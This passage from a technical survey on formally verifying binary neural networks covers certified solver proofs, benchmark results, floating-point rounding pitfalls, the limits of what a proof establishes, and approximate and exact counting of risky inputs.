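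Similar problems have occurred with BNNs. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) describes 45 robustness questions about traffic-sign BNNs that were submitted to the 2023 competition. Four of the seven tools produced answers within the eight-minute limit, and each had between one and four wrong answers or missing witnesses. Marabou scored highest, with 18 correct answers and one error. α,β-CROWN had 39 correct answers but three errors, and scored below zero because the competition penalizes errors heavily. All the correct answers were yes, so no tool proved any image robust.

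The property in these questions treats a tie as a violation, so a witness can satisfy the property even when the deployed program breaks the tie in favour of the correct class. The replay should therefore check the class that the program returns as well as the scores.

### Proving a no

An unsatisfiability proof is a list of clauses that ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. Each clause must follow from the formula and the earlier clauses by a step that a simple program can check. The checker assumes that all the clause's literals are false and applies unit propagation. If this leads to a contradiction, the clause follows, and the checker can use it in later steps.

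The 28-clause formula for the small network has a proof of two lines, in the same notation as the formula:

```
-2 0
0
```

The first line of the proof is the clause "not-x2". The checker assumes that x2 is true and reaches the first contradiction in the hand-worked refutation. The second line is the empty clause, so the checker assumes nothing. Propagation from "not-x2" leads to the second contradiction, which completes the proof. The solver had to discover that x2 was a useful guess, but the checker only has to follow the proof. Proofs for large networks can still be enormous, because no proof format gives short proofs for all safe networks unless NP = coNP.

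Standard proof formats have no step for "this clause follows from that neuron". MiniSatCS, which handles neurons without clauses, therefore cannot document its no answers. Yang and colleagues developed a solver, a proof format and a checker that all work with neurons directly:

1. The solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, reads one line per neuron. When a neuron's counting rule contributes to a learned clause, the solver writes the inference into the proof.
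2. A translator notes which earlier clauses each ordinary step needs, so that the checker does not have to search for them.
3. The checker, cake_xlrup-BNN, goes through the steps and accepts or rejects the proof.

Only the checker has to be correct, because it rejects the proof if the solver or the translator makes a false step. Yang and colleagues proved the checker correct down to its machine code, using a verified compiler called CakeML, so compiling it cannot have introduced a bug. But they had to switch off some of the solver's simplifications, such as replacing one variable in a neuron with another that always has the same value, because the proof format cannot express them.

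Their worked example contains a neuron whose output x4 is true when at least two of x1, not-x2 and x3 are true. The formula also contains the clause "not-x4", which has the number 3. The first step that the solver derives is:

```
i 4 -1 -3 0 b l 1 0 u 3 0
```

This step adds clause 4, "not-x1 or not-x3". The part after `b l` identifies the neuron that implies it, here the first, and the part after `u` identifies the single-literal clause used with it, here clause 3. If clause 4 were false, x1 and x3 would both be true. Two of the neuron's three conditions would then hold, so x4 would have to be true. But clause 3 makes x4 false, so clause 4 must hold. Six more steps lead to the empty clause.

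The hand refutation for the small network used only six of the 24 neuron clauses. A proof in this format could derive those six from the neurons and then add "not-x2" and the empty clause.

Reading neurons directly also leaves less to trust outside the proof. If the network is encoded in CNF, a valid proof shows that the clauses are unsatisfiable, but readers still have to trust that the encoder correctly translated each neuron into thousands of clauses. A person can check a neuron written on one line by comparing its literals and threshold with the weights.

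### How many answers could be certified

Yang and colleagues tested their tools on 960 robustness questions about BNNs of various sizes. The answer was yes for 835 of them, which they describe as straightforward to certify. For the other 125, they compared three ways of obtaining a certified no, with a limit of 500 seconds for each tool. The solvers included CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, and RoundingSat, the pseudo-Boolean solver that Jia and Rinard also tested.

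| Form of the neurons | Solver and checker | No answers found | No answers certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses (CNF) | CaDiCaL, cake_lpr | 77 | 77 |
| Pseudo-Boolean inequalities | RoundingSat, VeriPB | 123 | 67 |
| Native neurons | CryptoMiniSat-BNN, cake_xlrup-BNN | 125 | 124 |

The CNF route's failures happened during solving, while most of the pseudo-Boolean route's happened during proof checking. RoundingSat's 56 uncertified answers were almost certainly correct, since the native route certified all but one of the 125 questions, but someone using only RoundingSat would have had no checked proof for them. The test also did not use the formally verified version of VeriPB.

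On questions that both routes certified, solving and checking with native neurons was 9 times faster than the CNF route and 18 times faster than the pseudo-Boolean one. Writing proofs is therefore practical for BNNs of this size. Yang and colleagues describe the networks that earlier SAT-based methods could handle as toy-sized, with hundreds of neurons and a few layers, so the 99% success rate may not hold for larger networks.

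Running benchmarks through the checker also exposed a bug in Yang and colleagues' own solver. For each neuron, the solver counts how many literals are true and how many have no value yet. When the neuron's output is false, the solver restates its condition using the opposite literals. For h1 in the small network, "h1 is false" becomes "at least two of not-x1, not-x2 and not-x3 are true". The solver changed the literals in the condition but not in the code that updates the counts. Setting x1 to true would then count as making one of the three true, when it actually makes one false. This led the solver to incorrect conclusions. Yang and colleagues write that ordinary testing would hardly have found the bug.

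Without proofs, we can still test a verifier on questions with known answers. The 2026 competition included a set called SAT ReLU, made by turning 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3SAT formulas into ReLU networks. The construction from the NP-completeness proof would turn such formulas into BNNs. Another set, SoundnessBench, contains hidden witnesses that common attacks have difficulty finding. These tests can reveal that a verifier is faulty, but they do not certify its answer to a new question.

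Tests of this kind matter because the competition does not require tools to prove their no answers. A tool loses points for a wrong no only if someone can show a witness. Otherwise, the wrong answer scores the same as a correct one. Ladner and colleagues call requiring proofs a longer-term goal.

### Reporting a timeout

A timeout, a crash or a lack of memory is neither a yes nor a no. When Narodytska and colleagues tested 200 photo-background images at a change of three brightness levels, the plain SAT solver proved 20 robust and left 93 unanswered, so the share of robust images lies between 10% and 56.5%. Leaving out the unanswered questions would give 19%, but this assumes that the unanswered images resemble the others. There is little reason to assume this, since hard questions are the ones that time out.

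Jia and Rinard handle this well by listing timeouts in a separate column. A report of certified results also needs a category for questions where the solver returned no but the checker did not finish. The remaining one of the 125 questions belongs in that category.

### Why rounding matters less for BNNs

Computers store real numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the number format and the order of the additions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2^24 + 1 - 2^24. In 32-bit arithmetic the result is 0, because 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24, while 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct result, 1. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on such differences, and every verifier they tested failed to detect some of them.

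The problem also affects networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took images that an exact verifier had certified as robust. They dimmed each one until it only just passed verification, used the verifier to find the most dangerous allowed change, and then added tiny random changes. They tried this on 64 images with five common ways of computing the network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an allowed image that the running network misclassified, although the verifier had ruled this out.

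The whole-number sums in a BNN's binary layers avoid this problem. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly, so software that stores +1 and -1 as floating-point numbers gets the same sum in any order, as long as it simply adds them up. The limit is lower in some 16-bit formats. It is 256 in bfloat16, so hardware that also adds in bfloat16 could get the wrong sum for a neuron with 784 inputs.

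Decimals can still enter a BNN in three places.

Jia and Rinard's input scaling rounds pixels to multiples of 0.61, so the rounded value changes at a brightness of 0.305. Close to that point, a rounding error can change which value the network receives. An 8-bit image has only 256 brightness levels, so one can run each through the deployed scaling code and give the results to the encoder.

A batch-normalized neuron with the constants b = -0.2, μ = 0.1, γ = 0.3 and α = σ = 1 outputs +1 when its inputs sum to 0, because 0 - 0.2 - 0.1 + 0.3 = 0. The same steps in 32-bit arithmetic also give exactly 0, but in 64-bit arithmetic they give about -5.6 × 10^-17, which changes the output to -1. An encoder that calculates the threshold in 64-bit arithmetic gets a tiny positive number instead of 0 and rounds it up to 1. If the deployed network uses 32 bits, the encoded neuron is then wrong on every input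 with a sum of 0. This can only happen when a threshold falls almost exactly on a whole number, but a network has many thresholds. The simplest remedy is to calculate the whole-number thresholds once and use them in the deployed network too.

An unbinarized last layer can produce class scores with decimals, and rounding can then decide a near-tie. The traffic-sign networks of Postovan and Erașcu also have decimals in earlier layers, because their blocks end with batch normalization and pass its results on.

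The solver can introduce rounding errors too. Jia and Rinard point out that integer programming solvers typically use floating-point numbers. A no from such a solver is therefore less certain than a no from a SAT solver, even when the network is fully binary.

### What a valid proof does not catch

A checker can confirm that a formula has no solution, but not that the formula describes the right network and the right unsafe behavior. Any of the following errors can therefore lead to a "no" that is useless even though its proof is valid.

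| Error | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No input satisfies the precondition | the answer is no for every output, often almost at once | drop the output part and ask again |
| Wrong comparison or tie rule | witnesses fail on replay, or no sign at all if the answer is no | compare the encoding with the network on random inputs |
| Someone changed the network after verification | the deployed file differs from the verified one | compare fingerprints of the files |
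| The property misses the real hazard | failures in use lie outside the precondition | evaluate the property on known failures |

The solver also answers no when no input satisfies the precondition. To check whether this explains the no to the second question about the small network, we can delete the clause "y" (the entry `7 0`) from the formula, change the number of clauses to 27 and run the solver again. It can now return x1 = x2 = x3 = +1 with y = -1. The answer is yes, so at least one input satisfies the precondition and the original no had another cause.

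Suppose that the user limits every input to +1 or -1 but writes "x2 = 0", intending 0 to mean false. No input satisfies both conditions, so the solver answers no for both y = +1 and y = -1, although the network must output one of them. It still answers no when the condition on y is removed, which reveals the mistake. A checker would accept the proofs of all three answers because the input conditions do contradict each other. The proofs need not involve any neurons, which is another sign of the mistake.

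A tester can check the encoding by fixing the input variables to random values, letting the solver work out the rest and comparing every neuron with the deployed network. In an example by Narodytska and colleagues, the printed rule has the comparison the wrong way round, and three of the four possible inputs reveal the error. An error of one in a threshold is harder to find. If a neuron has 784 random inputs and a threshold of 392, the number of inputs that agree with their weights is exactly 392 about 3% of the time, so a thousand tests will almost certainly catch the error. If the threshold is 700, random tests will almost never get close to it. For first-layer neurons, it is better to construct two inputs, one with exactly as many agreements as the threshold requires and one with one fewer. Tied class scores need separate tests.

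A proof no longer covers a network that has been retrained or compressed, and it may not cover one that has been converted to another file format. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, shows whether the weights and preprocessing code have changed. If they have, the user can repeat the verification or prove that the old and new networks are equivalent, which transfers all earlier results to the new one.

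A missed hazard is the hardest error to test for, because testing for it requires knowing what can go wrong. Suppose the small network must never output +1 when x1 and x2 are both -1, but someone verifies only the question with x1 = +1. The proof is valid, but the network still fails on (-1, -1, -1). Evaluating the property on this known failure shows that the precondition excludes it. Good tests of this kind come from known failures of similar systems and from inputs that domain experts consider dangerous.

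### What a certified no allows someone to claim

A certified no supports the claim that no input meeting this precondition makes this network, with these weights, thresholds and tie rule, produce this output. The person making the claim should publish the property, the formula, the proof and the hash of the network so that others can repeat the check. Without a checked proof, the claim is only that a particular solver found no witness.

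A certified proof covers only the stated property and the inputs that satisfy the precondition. If 138 of 200 test images have certified proofs of robustness, those 138 images are robust to the stated change, but applying the 69% rate to similar images gives only a statistical estimate. For the small network, the certified no means that y is -1 whenever x1 is +1 and x2 equals x3. This covers two of the eight inputs, and the network outputs +1 on four of the other six.

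## Counting the risky inputs

In the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, 835 of the 960 robustness questions had the answer yes, meaning that some input near the given image is misclassified. They consider such answers potentially uninformative, because training is a statistical process and such an input is to be expected. The argument goes back to *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019), which points out that developers usually claim only that a network behaves well with high probability. A survey, *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020), also notes that a few counterexamples seem acceptable for a neural network, though not for a conventional program.

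Whether the number of risky inputs matters depends on how inputs are chosen. A faulty sensor flips bits at random, so one risky input among millions of harmless ones hardly matters. An attacker searches for risky inputs and needs only one. A yes answer, which means that at least one risky input exists, is therefore enough when the threat is an attacker or when the network must never break the rule. The count helps when faults are random or when comparing two networks that both have risky inputs.

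### The counting question and its complexity

The counting question is how many inputs satisfy the risk property. In the small network, four inputs have x1 = +1, and two of them, (+1, +1, -1) and (+1, -1, +1), give y = +1. The count for "x1 = +1 and y = +1" is therefore 2, half of the inputs that meet the precondition.

Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is called model counting. It belongs to #P ("sharp P"), the class of problems that involve counting the witnesses for a question in NP. Counting is at least as hard as the yes-or-no question, because the answer is yes exactly when the count is above zero. It can also be much harder. For example, if every clause in a formula is an "or" of two variables without "not", setting every variable to true satisfies it, so the yes-or-no question is trivial. But Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the solutions of such formulas is as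 hard as any problem in #P. Toda later showed that a single #P answer is enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time. That hierarchy contains NP, coNP and 2QBF, so it includes the question of whether some choice of biases makes a network safe.

Baluta and colleagues prove that counting for BNNs is #P-hard by turning a CNF formula into a network, much as Goyal and Dutta do. The printed construction needs two corrections. It gives a clause with m literals the offset m instead of m - 1, so the clause's neuron outputs +1 on every input. It also gives each clause its own inputs, which changes the count. For example, the three-clause formula built into the small network earlier has 5 solutions, but with separate inputs for each clause, the network would output +1 on 7·7·7 = 343 of 512 inputs.

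Approximating the count is hard too. An estimate guaranteed to be within a fixed factor of the true count must be zero exactly when the true count is zero, so computing one also answers the yes-or-no question. But a program can produce such estimates by calling a SAT solver many times, and the practical counters work this way.

### Counting inputs instead of assignments

An encoding that answers a yes-or-no question correctly can still give the wrong count. In the small network, all hidden neurons have weight +1 in the output, so setting one of them to false can never help to make y true. To find out whether y can be +1, an encoder could therefore leave out the clauses that force a neuron to be true, keep only those that force it to be false, and still get the correct answer.

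The shortened formula would give the wrong count. On (+1, +1, -1), all three hidden neurons should be true, but the shortened formula allows any one of them to be false while y is still true. That input therefore has four satisfying assignments instead of one. The input (+1, -1, +1) has one, so a counter would return five solutions for two risky inputs.

The safe approach is projected counting, which counts the distinct combinations of input values and ignores all other variables. It also counts an input only once when the encoding leaves auxiliary variables undetermined. Baluta and colleagues give an example from a cardinality network, where one input corresponds to two assignments because the formula never fixes one of the sorted outputs.

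### Estimating by random halving

A solver can count a few risky inputs by listing them. It finds one, adds a clause that forbids it, and repeats until the answer is no. With billions of risky inputs, this takes too long, so an approximate counter first reduces their number at random:

1. Choose each input variable with probability one half, and toss a coin for "even" or "odd".
2. Require the number of true variables among the chosen ones to be even or odd, as the coin decided. This is a parity constraint, or XOR constraint.
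3. Add more such constraints until few enough risky inputs remain to list.
4. If m constraints leave n inputs, estimate the total as n·2^m.

Because of the coin toss, each risky input satisfies a constraint with probability one half. If 60 risky inputs satisfy all ten constraints, the estimated total is 60 · 2¹⁰ = 61,440.

A parity constraint halves the count only on average, and the small network is a bad case. Its output is +1 on the four inputs with an even number of +1s. There are 16 possible parity constraints on three variables. Twelve of them leave two of the four inputs, which doubles to the correct estimate of 4. The other four include no variables or all three, and they leave all four inputs or none, so the estimate is 8 or 0.

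The estimate is more reliable when more inputs remain. Any two inputs survive independently of each other, so if 64 are expected to remain, the standard deviation is at most 8. The counter therefore stops while dozens of inputs still remain. It also repeats the procedure with new constraints and takes the median estimate.

Parity constraints are awkward for an ordinary SAT solver. With 100 inputs, a typical constraint contains about 50 variables, and writing it directly in CNF would take 2^49 clauses. Yang and colleagues' solver accepts parity constraints without this conversion and handles them like a system of linear equations.

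### What the estimate guarantees

The user sets a tolerance ε and an allowed failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 - δ, the estimate c then satisfies

true count / (1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε) · true count.

With the usual settings of ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, an estimate of 1,000 means that the true count is between about 556 and 1,800, with probability at least 0.8. This probability refers to the counter's random choices and doesn't measure how often risky inputs occur in use.

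Each estimated count can be off by a factor of up to 1.8. When two counts are compared, the errors can go in opposite directions, so the guarantee establishes which count is larger only if the estimates differ by a factor of more than 1.8·1.8 = 3.24. Baluta and colleagues trained networks to predict income from census data and estimated how often changing "female" to "male" changes the prediction. In one network, the change raised the predicted income on 9.13% of inputs and lowered it on 2.07%. These estimates differ by a factor of 4.4, which is enough to establish the direction if both are within a factor of 1.8 of the true counts. In another network, the change raised the prediction on 5.84% of inputs and lowered it on 10.19%, a factor of 1.7, which is too small to establish the direction.

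The same problem affects their test of adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data. They report that the network trained without them had fewer risky inputs in 11 of 16 comparisons. The largest difference was a factor of 1.86, so the guarantee doesn't support any of the 16.

Estimates can be more accurate than their error bound guarantees. For three of the census questions, tightening ε from 0.8 to 0.1 changed the results by at most about 10%, but the runs took 11 to 26 times as long.

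### Certified counts

A wrong count is harder to notice than a wrong yes, because there is no single input to rerun as a check. Yang and colleagues therefore extended their solver and proof checker to counting. The certificate lists the inputs that remain after the parity constraints, and the checker confirms that each is a solution. An unsatisfiability proof then shows that none is missing. They also proved the guarantee in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The remaining assumption is that the random choices were really random. The certified count is still an estimate, with the same tolerance as before.

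They ran several counters on the 960 questions, with a limit of 5,000 seconds.

| Counter | Form of the neurons | Type of count | Questions counted | Counts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganak | clauses | exact | 424 | no certificates |
| ApproxMC | clauses | approximate | 770 | no certificates |
| ApproxMC-PB | pseudo-Boolean inequalities | approximate | 816 | no certificates |
| ApproxMC-BNN | native | approximate | 868 | no certificates |
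| ApproxMCCert | clauses | approximate | 663 | 41 |
| ApproxMCCert-BNN | native | approximate | 832 | 827 |

The native counter certified 86% of the questions, compared with 4% for the clause-based version. On the questions both certified (at most 41), it was 218 times faster. Most of the advantage comes from the certificates. Without them, native neurons raised the number of counts only from 770 to 868. A certificate must record a value for every variable in each listed solution, and the CNF encoding adds a very large number of auxiliary variables.

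Counting still takes much longer than answering yes or no. The same solver answered all 960 yes-or-no questions within 75 seconds each when it did not have to write proofs, while the best counter had not finished 92 questions after 5,000 seconds.

### Earlier counters

NPAQ, by Baluta and colleagues, was the first tool to count risky inputs of BNNs with a guarantee. It encodes the neurons as cardinality networks in CNF and passes the formula to an approximate counter. The team tested it on 84 snapshots of networks with up to 51,410 parameters. NPAQ finished 1,025 of 1,056 counts within 24 hours each, and 26 of the 31 failures were on robustness questions.

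A decision diagram makes an exact count possible. The diagram for the small network only has to track whether the number of +1s so far is even or odd, so it has one node for x1, two for x2 and two for x3. The count starts at the bottom. Each x3 node leads to "true" for one of the two values of x3, so it gets the number 1. Each x2 node leads to both x3 nodes and gets 1 + 1 = 2, and the x1 node gets 2 + 2 = 4. The 2 at the x2 node for x1 = +1 is the count from the start of this section.

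Building the diagram takes the most computation. Shih and others proposed in 2019 to learn it by trial and error. Their program starts with a candidate diagram and uses a SAT solver to search for an allowed input on which it differs from the network. The program uses each such input to correct the diagram, and repeats the search until the solver shows that none remain and the diagram is exact. A diagram with n nodes takes n solver calls and more than 6n² runs of the network, which is over six million runs for 1,000 nodes.

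In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) instead build the diagram directly from the neurons. They start with a diagram of the allowed inputs, add one layer at a time, and keep only the values that the previous layer can produce. This gives one diagram per class, so it also shows which wrong classes the network assigns to the risky inputs. They report that the learning method took 403 seconds on a network with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons, with up to six flips, and that theirs took about 3 seconds on a larger network. Without a limit on the flips, their tool needed three hours and 153 million nodes for a network with 36 inputs, and ran out of time on one with 64.

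Both teams mostly used images of 10 by 10 pixels and allowed only a few flipped pixels. For questions this small, running the network on every allowed image is faster than either tool. In the table, the times for this method are based on an assumed speed of a million runs per second, and the other times are averages that Zhang and colleagues measured.

| Pixels | Hidden layers | Flips allowed | Images | Every image | Decision diagram | NPAQ |
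|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50, 20 | 4 | 4.1 million | 4 s | 45 s | 1,862 s |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 4 | 4.1 million | 4 s | 1,505 s | 9,008 s |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 4 | 15.7 billion | 4.4 hours | 6 s | 7,979 s |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 6 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 10 years | 238 s | not tested |

The diagrams perform far better on the larger images than anything else in the table. Layer width seems to matter more than the number of pixels. With 100 pixels and a hidden layer of 100 neurons, the tool failed on all ten images at six flips.

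Zhang and colleagues also used their exact counts to check NPAQ. Of 115 estimates, 89 (77%) were within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count. NPAQ's guarantee is at least 80%, but a shortfall of three estimates could easily be chance. NPAQ may also not have been wrong in all of the other 26 cases, because some of the paper's own figures conflict. For the network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, the paper reports that 97% of the images within four flips are risky on average. But according to its table of safe distances, the share is 3% or less for four of the ten test images, so the average cannot exceed 70%. The diagrams are exact in principle, but the tool produces no certificate that would show which number is wrong.

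Random sampling is another fast alternative. Baluta and colleagues report that 11.1% of the images within two flips are risky for one of their networks. Sampling 100,000 images from a region with that share would take a tenth of a second and estimate the share to within a few tenths of a percentage point, while an estimate within a factor of 1.8 could be anywhere from 6% to 20%. They reject sampling because it fails for rare events, and they are right about those cases. In their tests, NPAQ's solving time hardly depended on how common the risky inputs were.

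### What a share of inputs means

All these counts weight every allowed input equally, but real inputs are not equally likely. The difference is clearest for trojan attacks, in which someone trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain small pattern. In one network that Baluta and colleagues trained this way, the attack worked on 77.70% of the test images with the pattern, but on only 0.19% of all possible images with it. Most possible images look like static, and an attacker would put the pattern on a real image, so the 77.70% figure is the relevant measure of the danger.

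The census networks have a similar problem. Their 66 input bits allow many combinations of age, education and occupation that few or no people have, and each of these counts as much as a common combination. The 9.13% is therefore a share of possible records rather than of people.

If every allowed image around a reference image counts equally, those with the most flipped pixels dominate the count. With 100 pixels and up to five flips, 95% of the images have exactly five. If each pixel fails independently with a small probability, most real images will have fewer flips. In the small network with the reference (+1, +1, +1), four of the eight possible inputs give a different output, namely those in which exactly one or all three values are flipped. If each value flips independently with a probability of 10%, the probability of a different output is 0.243 + 0.001 = 24.4%.

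Weighted counting weights each input by its probability instead of counting all inputs equally. Baluta and colleagues leave it to future work, but if the input variables are independent, a decision diagram can do it in the same single pass by multiplying each branch by its probability. The pixels of real photographs depend on each other, so this method is much better suited to modeling random faults than the scenes a camera will see.

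### The smallest change that causes a failure

The other way to refine a yes answer is to find the distance to the nearest witness, which requires no counting. If a witness exists within distance r, one also exists within every larger distance, so a binary search can find the smallest distance by repeating the yes-or-no question. For an image of 784 black-or-white pixels, ten questions are enough. Each yes answer also comes with a witness, which may be closer than the distance tested and so shorten the search.

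Kim and Luedtke note that the same search yields counterfactual explanations, such as the smallest change to a loan application that would have led to a different decision. Shi and colleagues use decision diagrams to find the smallest distance without a search and to compute a network's expected robustness.

The share of risky inputs does not grow steadily with distance. Around (+1, +1, +1) in the small network, 3 of the 4 inputs within one flip are risky (75%), compared with 3 of the 7 within two flips (43%) and 4 of the 8 within three (50%). Zhang and colleagues therefore move one flip at a time when they look for a distance at which the share stays below a limit.

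The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same image. For one picture of a 0, Zhang and colleagues found that a network with 100 hidden neurons tolerated any single pixel flip but not every pair of flips. With up to four flips, at most 3% of the resulting images were risky. The one-flip limit is the better figure to report when the concern is an attacker, and the 3% is better when the concern is random pixel faults.

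The smallest distance is also easier to document. A witness at distance 2 and a checked proof that none exists at distance 1 establish that the smallest distance is 2, with no tolerance or failure probability. If the solver times out before finding the exact distance, the result is still a range. For example, with a witness at distance 8 and a proof that none exists within distance 4, the nearest failure is between five and eight flips away.
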